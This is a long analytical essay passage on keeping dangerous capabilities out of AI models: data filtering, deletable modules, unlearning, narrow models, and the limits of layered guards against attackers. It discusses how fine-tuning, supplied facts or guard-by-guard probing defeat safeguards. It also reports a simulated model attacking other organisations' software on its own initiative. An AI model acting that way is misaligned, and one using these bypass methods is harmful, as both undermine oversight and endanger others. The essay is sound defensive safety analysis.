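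Rathi and Radford's classifier labels each token using the words on both sides, because "virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term. During training, the software either ignores the model's errors on medical tokens, so that the model learns nothing from predicting them, or also hides those tokens from the model. Hiding them removed more of the model's medical ability. At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

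The models filtered in this way scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology and not measurably worse in other subjects. When asked ordinary health questions, they gave answers such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Rathi and Radford found that blanking out medical tokens in a model's training data made the model easier to control, even though a model has to recognise a subject to refuse to discuss it. After the same refusal training, this model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one and did not start refusing harmless ones. A model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers' explanation is that the first model only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The same models were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so a developer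 could not train them to discuss neurology but refuse questions about infectious disease.

Filtering bad behaviour out of a model seems to work less well than filtering out facts. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to trick into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the difference arises because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to go along with a harmful request needs no special knowledge.

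#### Whether filtering holds up in larger models

Rathi and Radford found that filtering made a bigger difference as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and that a poor classifier could still work if they set it to remove more data. But Shilov and colleagues worry that larger models learn more from each example, so the few dangerous documents a filter misses may matter more.

These views are compatible, because Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. A larger filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart than a smaller one does and still learn more about the forbidden subject. With every method they tried, restoring the subject also took a smaller share of the original computing in larger models. All of these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

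In a LessWrong post, O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while but thinks "it won't hold up as model capabilities improve", because an attacker can still fine-tune the model or supply the missing facts, and a model that reasons better will do more with those facts.

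### Confining a subject to removable parameters

A document that slips past a filter teaches the whole network. Shilov and colleagues tried to make such mistakes matter less. They train the model on the dangerous text but steer what it learns into a small part of the network, which they later delete:

1. Reserve a few parameters in every layer for the subject. In their main experiment this was one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token.
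2. Sort the training text into the subject, definitely other subjects, and unsure.
3. When the model reads text on the subject, adjust only the reserved parameters. When it reads text that is definitely about something else, switch the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without them. Train normally on the unsure text.
4. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

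Even when the sorters miss text on the subject, what the model learns from it tends to end up in the reserved parameters. Once those parameters have specialised, new text on the subject changes them most. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing its knowledge of Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, so the equivalent of less than 1% of the missed text had leaked into the rest of the network. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

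They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, by deleting parameters. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also lacked medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general knowledge, the model with deleted parameters was worse at biology than either comparison model, and it kept some of the chemistry and medicine that the stricter filter removed. It lost about as much general knowledge as it would have from training with 5% less computing. To test whether the removal would last, the researchers fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology as well as a model that had never had biology removed.

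| Treatment | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million |
| Confining biology and deleting it | 92 million |

The models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge, so the evidence is their losses on encyclopedia articles. Shilov and colleagues also expect that their model, like one trained on filtered data, would still be able to use dangerous facts supplied in a prompt.

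#### Modules for several subjects

Filtering the training data produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so a company that wanted one version for vaccine laboratories and another for the public would have to train both from scratch. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a small separate module to every layer for each sensitive subject and trains each module on text about its subject. After training, the developer can delete the modules for any combination of subjects, so one training run with four subjects gives 16 possible versions.

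The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each made up about a quarter of one per cent of the training text. In a model of 800 million parameters, deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering that subject out of the training text, and performance on the other subjects stayed close to normal. When the team labelled only part of the sensitive text, their method removed far more of a subject than filtering did. The separation was incomplete because the general part of the network still learned from about half the batches of sensitive text. Lowering that share isolates a subject better but makes the model worse at it when the module is on.

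Roland and colleagues measure removal by a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A perfect removal would score 0. In a trial on children's stories, a topic that the team had deleted scored 0.61, and a topic that a filter had removed scored 0.65. A model that had never seen a story about deadlines could therefore predict one as well as an ordinary model two-thirds of the way through its training. Predicting such a story mostly takes ordinary English, so loss can show that the specialised part is gone only if the ordinary language around it is small by comparison.

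Subjects removed by deleting a module were about as hard to restore as subjects filtered out of the training data, but the test allowed an attacker only about half a million tokens of text. The researchers expect that more text would restore part of the ability, even in filtered models. The gap between models with a module and models without it widened as the models grew, across seven sizes up to 5 billion parameters.

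The method's classification depends on the copy of the model. A copy released without the virology module is inherently safer with respect to virology, because it doesn't contain the module's weights for anyone to steal or unlock. If the developer keeps the module on its servers and switches it on for approved users, the capability is still in its inventory, and the approval process is a procedural safeguard.

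Some Anthropic staff worked on the project, but the company has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), from other researchers, extends the idea to separate knowledge by its source instead of its subject. It reports an average of 56.0% on four general tests, against 55.5% for a standard model of the same size.

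### Unlearning after training

Filtering and confinement both require a new training run. Unlearning starts from a finished model, which makes it far cheaper. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), goes as follows:

1. Collect some text on the subject to remove and some on other subjects.
2. Fine-tune the model so that its internal signals turn to noise when it reads the first kind of text and stay as they were when it reads the second.
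3. Test the model on both.

Unlearning works very well in the short term. When Rathi and Radford compared the unlearning method RMU with their filters, the unlearned model began with by far the worst predictions of medical text, but it also recovered fastest. At the largest size, it needed one-thirteenth as much fine-tuning text as the model trained with blanked tokens, and two-thirds as much as the model whose filter removed whole documents. Its loss dropped almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually, as one would expect of models learning something for the first time.

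The likely reason is that unlearning disrupts the model's access to the knowledge but leaves most of it in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found the same with circuit breaking, a related technique that diverts the model's internal signals when it processes harmful text. It rapidly lost its effect when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. A company that downloaded such a model and adapted it for office work could remove the safeguard without meaning to or noticing.

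Unlearning can also damage harmless abilities close to the target. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), harmful and harmless work in the same field share vocabulary and sentence patterns, and the model processes them similarly until its later layers. Networks also store more features than they can keep separate, so unrelated abilities overlap. Existing methods protect general abilities such as trivia and common coding, but not the legitimate work closest to the target, such as patching the kind of flaw an attacker would exploit.

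By the fine-tuning test, unlearning is closer to refusal training than to filtering, so "inherent" is too generous a label for it. It can still be worth having as an added layer. Models trained with circuit breaking failed O'Brien and colleagues' biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer, which filtering alone could not achieve. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best results across the different attacks. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also supplied the facts, every defence failed, including the combination.

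### Narrow-purpose models

A filter on training data keeps out only what someone thought to list. A developer can instead define one task, collect only the data it needs, train a model on those data, and check that the model can do little else. A model that reads X-rays, for example, doesn't need chemistry papers, so its training data would include none. The developer gives up the other abilities of a general model, which are the reason for building most commercial models.

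Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA sequences, is a narrow model whose training data were also filtered. The data cover genomes from all the domains of life, but the developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. Genome databases record which organism a sequence came from, so an exclusion like this does not need a classifier to predict a document's topic.

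*Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) describes Evo 2's training data as containing no viral genomes, but *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) lists bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, among the released data. Saying that Evo 2 was "trained without viruses" would therefore overstate what its developers did, since they kept viruses that are useful for studying bacteria. Leaving out a set of genomes also doesn't prove that the model learned nothing about them. About 8% of the human genome consists of the remains of ancient viruses, and Evo 2 trained on human DNA.

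Making a model narrow protects only against hazards outside its task. A DNA model will not help anyone break into a bank, but it still poses biological hazards, which its developers had to filter for.

### Checking that a capability is absent

A developer who claims to have left a capability out of a model has to first identify the capability, as an engineer identifies a hazard, and then find a test for it. The simplest check is to compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the filter. If the unfiltered model also fails the test, the result does not show whether the filter worked. Rathi and Radford could not use medical exams to test their smaller models because even the unfiltered ones were too weak.

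The format of a test can greatly affect a model's score. O'Brien and colleagues started from a set of four-option biology questions on which always picking the longest answer would score 46%. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and made a separate set in which the model never sees the options side by side. Even on the reduced set, some attacks on the models' internal signals raised the multiple-choice scores but not the scores on the separate set. The researchers suspect that these attacks improved the models' guessing.

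A model that scores at chance may still have some of the knowledge being tested. On 868 four-way questions, pure guessing gives 25% on average, and luck moves the score by up to about 2.9 points either way 95% of the time (1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 868) = 0.029). By the formula used above for Chen and colleagues' scores, a model that beats chance by 2.9 points has the knowledge to answer about 3.8% of the questions. That is 33 of the 868, so a model could have this much knowledge and still appear to be guessing, and whether that matters depends on which questions it can answer.

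The questions are also only a proxy for dangerous capability, because they test factual knowledge, and helping somebody do serious harm takes planning, troubleshooting and the use of laboratory tools or software as well as facts. A model that does badly on the questions might still be useful to somebody who already has the facts, so the developer should repeat the tests with the relevant documents in the prompt and with any search tools the model will have when deployed.

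Next, the developer should try to restore the capability by fine-tuning the model. A model that has undergone unlearning can have the lowest initial score of all and still recover fastest, so the speed of recovery is better evidence of whether the capability is absent than the initial score. The developer should compare that speed with how quickly a model that certainly never learned the subject picks it up. If the rates are about the same, the model under test is probably learning the subject from scratch. A much faster recovery suggests that it had the knowledge all along.

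Failed attempts to restore a capability put an upper bound on the danger only for the methods that the testers tried. The rule for events that have not happened applies here too, so if 300 independent attempts with one method all fail, its true success rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. Someone who tried the same thing 10,000 times might then succeed a hundred times. The 300 failures put no bound on the success rate of a method that nobody has thought of. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks could probably get more out of their models than their own attacks did.

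Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers rely too heavily on tests of the finished product. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, not because test aircraft didn't crash. For a model trained on filtered data, the equivalent evidence would be a record of which subjects the developer removed, how it found them, how much its classifier missed and how much it discarded. A low score on a test of the dangerous capability is much more convincing alongside such a record, because the record gives a reason to expect it.

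OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering harmful material out of their pretraining data, and Rathi and Radford say that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering. But when O'Brien and colleagues looked in 2025, none of the developers that mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they filtered out, how they did it, how much they removed, or how they judged whether it worked.

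## Judging whether the chemical rule carries over to AI

Filtering experiments show that a developer can keep at least some subjects out of a model. Following Kletz, a developer would try this first and consider refusals, classifiers and access rules only for whatever danger remained. The argument for applying his rule to AI has four premises:

1. The developer can separate the dangerous capability from the useful ones.
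2. A capability that the developer leaves out stays out.
3. Leaving it out does not move the danger somewhere else.
4. Guards fail more often than absence does.

None of these has to be entirely true for the argument to work. Let *D* be the yearly harm that the capability would cause if nobody guarded it. Let *g* be the share of that harm that would get past good guards, and *a* the share that would happen even if the developer had left the capability out, for example because somebody taught it to the model later. Let *V* be the yearly value of the legitimate uses that guards would allow and absence would rule out. Leaving the capability out is the better choice when

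(*g* − *a*) × *D* > *V*

If guards let through 5% of the harm and leaving the capability out lets through 1%, the developer should leave it out as long as the lost uses are worth less than 4% of *D*. Nobody can measure *D* for a rare catastrophe, so the formula cannot settle a case, but it does help locate a disagreement. In its terms, the first premise is that *V* is small, the second that *a* is small, and the fourth that *g* is much larger than *a*. The third needs another term, introduced below.

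### What earlier comparisons meant by inherent safety

Several authors have compared AI with engineering safety, but most were not making this argument. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson laid some of the groundwork without mentioning AI. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists four practices that many fields of engineering share, and puts inherently safe design first. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles into inherently safe design, safety reserves (making a thing stronger than it should need to be), safe fail (making sure it stays safe when it breaks down) and procedural safeguards.

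Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied those four categories to models that make predictions. His example of inherently safe design is an airship with no hydrogen in it. For AI, however, the hazard he considered was a model's mistakes. A complex model may come to rely on quirks in its training data and then fail when the quirks disappear. For example, a model that reads X-rays might learn to recognise the scanner at a hospital with many sick patients instead of the disease. Varshney's inherently safe model uses only features with a causal link to the outcome, and people can interpret it, so a reviewer can find the quirk and remove it. A follow-up, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), adds that explaining an opaque model afterwards does not make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule that the model uses. *Practical Solutions for Machine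 Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the scheme to self-driving cars, judged inherently safe AI to be far off, and concentrated on safe fail and safety margins.

A model that met Varshney's standard could still have a dangerous capability, and would exercise it more reliably. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses vocabulary closer to Kletz's. It compares an AI system's hazards to the hazardous materials in a chemical plant, and reserves the word "threat" for a hazard with intent to exploit a weakness. Methyl isocyanate has no intent, which matters a great deal for the fourth premise.

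Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that better safeguards could have helped to prevent the Bhopal accident. They praise plant measures such as double-walled tanks and systems that inject a neutraliser when somebody extracts a chemical without authorisation. For AI, they recommend refusal training, filters on requests and answers, circuit breakers and identity checks. All of these are added protections, whereas Kletz responded to Bhopal by asking why the plant had a full tank of the chemical.

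Their choice follows from their aims. They want states to compete in AI while keeping it from terrorists, and a state that wants the capability will not leave it out of its models. Their closest proposal to an inventory rule is an international ban on publishing the weights of models as skilled as expert virologists. The ban would limit who holds the hazard, but developers could still create it.

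Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) come closest to Kletz in *Unsafe at any AUC*, writing that it is better to design a system so that the points of hazard do not exist, and that AI research and development neglects this. But by "system" they mean the whole deployed arrangement, including the staff, their incentives and the company's culture, and they object to treating a property of a model as proof of safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also holds that model design alone cannot make an AI system safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends looking at the interactions between parts as well, because accidents can have more complicated causes than the failure of one part. On this view, a filtered model is at most one safer component, and someone still has to check what the developer connects it to.

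### Whether the danger comes apart from the use

Knowledge about biological weapons seems to separate well from a model's other knowledge, since O'Brien and colleagues' filter did little harm to their models' other abilities. Most users would never notice its absence, and a developer could give a separate version of the model to the few who need that knowledge.

Hacking skill is harder to separate from ordinary programming skill. Suppose a program copies whatever a user types into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the length. A long enough entry will overwrite other parts of the program's memory, and a skilled attacker can use that to take control. A programmer fixing the flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to notice the missing check and understand what a long entry would do. A model that could not recognize the problem would also write it into new software. A filter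 that removed the ability to find such flaws would therefore make the model a worse programmer, but removing only hacking manuals would leave most of that ability in place.

Roland and colleagues' result doesn't necessarily contradict this. They deleted a cybersecurity module and the model stayed close to normal on other subjects, but they measured how well the model predicted text about cybersecurity. A model that has lost the field's vocabulary and well-known techniques will predict such text badly, even if it can still reason about a piece of code.

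Weapons biology is more like chlorine at a waterworks, and cyber skill is more like gasoline, which is dangerous for the same reason that people buy it. A refinery can still hold less gasoline, and a developer can still avoid making the hazard larger than the product needs. After pretraining, developers choose which tasks a model practises. Leaving out exercises in breaking into networks should make a programming assistant only slightly less useful, though the model would still know how programs fail. That would count as minimising the hazard, but the developer would still need guards for the rest.

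### Whether an absent capability stays absent

An empty tank stays empty until someone fills it, but a capable model might work out for itself what its developer left out. How far it could get depends on the kind of knowledge. Reasoning alone can't produce results that have to be measured, such as how a particular organism behaves in the laboratory. Finding a flaw in a program takes attention and logic more than memory, because the flaw is in the code in front of the model. The second premise is therefore weakest for finding software flaws, as the first was.

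Users can also hand the missing facts to the model, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their tests. That adds little danger while models are weak, but the defence gets worse as they improve. A model that could read fifty papers, notice that two of them disagree and work out why an experiment failed would give the user something that none of the papers contained. If the model also has a search tool, the user doesn't need to find the papers. Keeping the subject out of reach then depends on restricting the search tool, which is added protection.

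Kroll and colleagues describe a similar accident. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 airliner needed little further examination because it had worked on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A developer who tests a filtered model by itself and then releases it with a browser and a document library likewise relies on evidence from a different system.

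Some missing capabilities are harder to add than others. A post on an online forum, *Safe AIs through engineering principles*, imagines tiny robots that could copy themselves if they had their own blueprints. It proposes keeping the blueprints on large computers and building the robots with too little memory to hold them, so that they could never replicate on their own, however they were programmed. A small model built for one task may have a similar limit. A large general model has plenty of room to learn a missing subject and lacks it only because nobody has taught it.

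A published model also has to stay safe for longer than one that a company runs on its own servers. The company controls who may fine-tune its model and can withdraw it when better attacks appear. Nobody can recall the copies of a published model, so it has to resist every method that anyone invents afterwards. A filtered model's weights will not change, but the documents, tools and fine-tuning methods around it will, so *a* rises.

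### Where the danger goes

When the Blue Plains sewage works gave up chlorine gas, its neighbours were safer whatever other cities did, because the cloud they feared could come only from the railcars near their homes. A person who wants help with an attack can go to any model that offers it. If a share *s* of the harm would happen anyway through other developers' models, the condition becomes

(1 − *s*) × (*g* − *a*) × *D* > *V*

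In the example above, the benefit of leaving the capability out was 4% of *D*. If four-fifths of the misuse would go elsewhere, that benefit falls to 0.8% of *D*. One careless developer can cause this by publishing the weights of a model that has the capability, since anyone can then copy them at almost no cost.

This objection applies to guards too, although people who raise it usually mean it as a case for them. An attacker whom a classifier turns away can go to the same rival model. If *s* is close to 1, neither measure prevents much misuse, and guards are better only because they prevent fewer legitimate uses. The remedy is a rule that binds every developer, such as the ban on publishing expert-virologist models that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Such a rule would be easier for developers to accept if they could publish a filtered version instead.

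The objection does not apply to harm that a model does without being asked. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked other organisations' software on its own initiative. A model without the skill could not have done so, whatever other companies had released. The neighbours at Blue Plains are the right comparison for accidents of this type, and *s* is zero.

Leaving a capability out can also take it away from people who need it for protection. Kletz saw this problem in his own industry, and in Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009) he complained that companies had applied "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" to things they should have kept, including experienced staff and knowledge of past accidents. The people running the Buncefield depot believed that cold petrol could not explode in the open air, although it had done so in New Jersey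 in 1983, France in 1991 and Italy in 1995. Kletz thought the accident might not have happened if one person there had known of one of these explosions and warned the others.

People often need to know how things go wrong in order to prevent it, and filtering might remove that knowledge along with the danger. This matters more when there are many defenders. The people who need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses work in a fairly small number of laboratories, and a company could check who they are. But anyone who writes or runs software has to defend it, so a list of approved users would leave out most defenders.

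### Guards against somebody who is looking for the gap

Layer of protection analysis multiplies the layers' failure probabilities, which is valid when the layers fail independently and the demands on them arrive at random. Unlike a runaway reaction, a person who wants to misuse an AI model can test one safeguard, find that it works, and try another, so these conditions may not hold.

Suppose a developer has three safeguards, and each misses one in a hundred wordings of a harmful request. If the misses are independent, one wording in a million gets past all three, so someone who tries 1,000 different wordings has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through.

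| How the guards fail | Chance of getting through within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% |
| A tenth of each guard's misses are common to all three | 63% |
| The attacker can beat the guards one at a time | 99.7% |

In the second case, about one wording in a thousand gets past all three guards, as one might expect if the same staff built them from the same examples. In the third case, the attacker can tell which guard stopped an attempt, and a trick for beating one guard still works when combined with tricks for the others. Each guard then takes about 100 tries to beat, so all three take about 300, compared with a million for independent guards facing blind attempts. Adding a fourth guard would multiply the attacker's work by a hundred in the first case and increase it by a third in the last.

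Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate their layered safeguards with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Kroll and colleagues consider this model outdated because it assumes that failures are random. They add that risk calculations of this kind often use failure rates claimed by the manufacturer, which hold only with proper maintenance. This criticism would fit Bhopal well.

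Guards that depend on a model's confidence in its own answers have a further weakness. Varshney discusses models that pass a case to a person when their confidence is low, but he warns that the confidence figure means little for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Somebody probing a classifier will naturally try such inputs, so the figure is least informative in the cases where the guard is most needed.

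Guarded models have done better in practice than the table suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some AI systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone succeeded. A company that runs a model itself can also limit the number of attempts. If it closes an account after ten blocked attempts, 1,000 attempts require 100 accounts, or 100 identities if it checks them. It can also fix a gap once it knows about it. But the first person to succeed can share the wording with everyone else, and that wording then works every time until the company notices, whereas one valve sticking does not cause others to stick.

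Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, conclude that probabilistic risk analysis is impractical for systems built on language models, especially against opponents who adapt. They recommend borrowing from a catalogue of more than 100 methods that need no probabilities, including filters of several different kinds and deliberate randomness, which makes a defence harder for opponents to learn. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the levels AI companies have set for themselves may be equivalent to safety integrity levels. But a safety integrity level limits how often a trip may fail, whereas the companies' levels describe which capabilities call for stronger safeguards.

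Getting past a guard takes persistence, which software can automate. Attackers can try to restore a subject that a model never learned, but they need good text on it, which O'Brien and colleagues found expensive to produce. Weights can also be stolen, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that companies could protect theirs from the most capable states. A thief who copies a guarded model leaves behind the account checks and classifiers, which run on the company's servers, but the stolen copy still lacks any subject that was never in the weights.

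The fourth premise is therefore strong for published models, which lose nearly all their safeguards on release, but weaker for a model that the developer runs and monitors.

Even a developer who accepts the chemical rule should keep some safeguards. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to a risk analysis, lifeboats would cost more than $1,000 million for each life they saved. He argues that a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. The factory at Monthey similarly kept its double casing when it cut its phosgene to 70 kg. For a filtered model, the equivalent of the lifeboats is a classifier that detects the subject the developer believes the filtering removed.

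### An AI that answers but does not act

Some researchers would leave out agency, which is broader than any one subject. A system has agency when it makes plans and acts in the world to reach goals. In February 2025 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and a dozen colleagues published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which argues that the danger comes largely from agency and proposes building a "Scientist AI" without it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. A researcher could ask how likely a drug is to work, and the system would return a probability and do nothing further.

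This is inherently safer design with respect to one hazard, a system that pursues its own goals against people's interests. It does much less about misuse, since a truthful answer about a weapon could still help someone cause harm. The paper also proposes using the system to check other companies' agents, by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm so that software can block it. In that role, the system would be an active safeguard against a hazard that someone else had not removed.

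Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the main case against this approach in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that a system that can act will outperform one that only answers, partly because it can choose what to look at and what to try next, and that customers will pay for the better performance. In the forum discussion of limited AIs, a critic likewise objected that such an AI would be less useful, and added that it would not help stop other people from building an unsafe one. The defender answered that limited systems could do the same work more slowly, which the critic compared to relying on slide rules.

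Bengio's proposal partly answers the second complaint, because a Scientist AI could serve as a check on other people's agents. It has more trouble with the premise that a hazard stays absent once removed. A short program could ask the system which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again, and the combination would be an agent. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the system refuse certain kinds of question or control who may connect software to it, and both measures are added protections. Still, an agent that someone has to assemble from outside may be easier to notice and interrupt than one whose goals came out of its training, and the builder would know what goal it had.

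### Not building it at all

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, signed the statement.

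A prohibition that everyone obeyed would be the only way to leave a capability out without a rival supplying it, so *s* would be zero. But *V* would include any cures and inventions the prohibited system might have produced, and the prohibition would have to hold in every country with enough computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues, writing before the statement, doubted that voluntary pauses could change the race between states. They propose deterrence instead, in which each state holds back because its rivals could sabotage a project that threatened them. They don't favor racing ahead either, and they call a project to let AI systems improve themselves in a rapid cycle "currently ill-advised".

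Another argument for prohibition rests on how risk is calculated. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a system has even a negligible chance of ending human life, a standard assessment would appear to assign infinite severity. Any probability above zero then gives an infinite risk, and no guard could make it acceptable. Taken literally, this would forbid far more than superintelligence, because few technologies can be proved to have no chance of causing catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues instead turn to the test of gross disproportion that HSE applies to chemical sites. Supporters of a prohibition therefore also need to argue that the chance is substantial, or that nobody can set an upper limit on it. The second claim is easier to defend, and Hansson's distinction between risk and uncertainty explains why it might be enough. When nobody knows the probabilities, there is little basis for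 a calculation that shows the guards to be sufficient.

Kletz summarized his 1978 rule as saying that designers should concentrate on eliminating hazards "where feasible" (as reported in AIChE, 2012). The rule did not ban large inventories, and he later called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas". Bengio's proposal fits this pattern because it offers another way to get much of the product. The call for prohibition resembles closing the plant, which is what eventually removed methyl isocyanate from Institute.

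Kletz had reasons for his moderation, though, that may not apply to superintelligence. He trusted good engineering to control the chemical inventories that plants could not eliminate, and he was writing about accidents with a limited reach, even if Bhopal later showed how large that reach could be. People who signed the 2025 statement mostly deny that either point holds for superintelligence. Someone could agree with everything Kletz wrote about chemical plants and still support the prohibition if they thought that nobody yet knows how to control such a system and that a failure might be impossible to survive.

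As worded, the statement is also less absolute than a ban because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as Britain puts it on the operator of a major-hazard site. This requires a regulator who can judge the proof, but no institution yet has the knowledge to do so for superintelligence, or the authority to enforce its judgement in every country that might build it.
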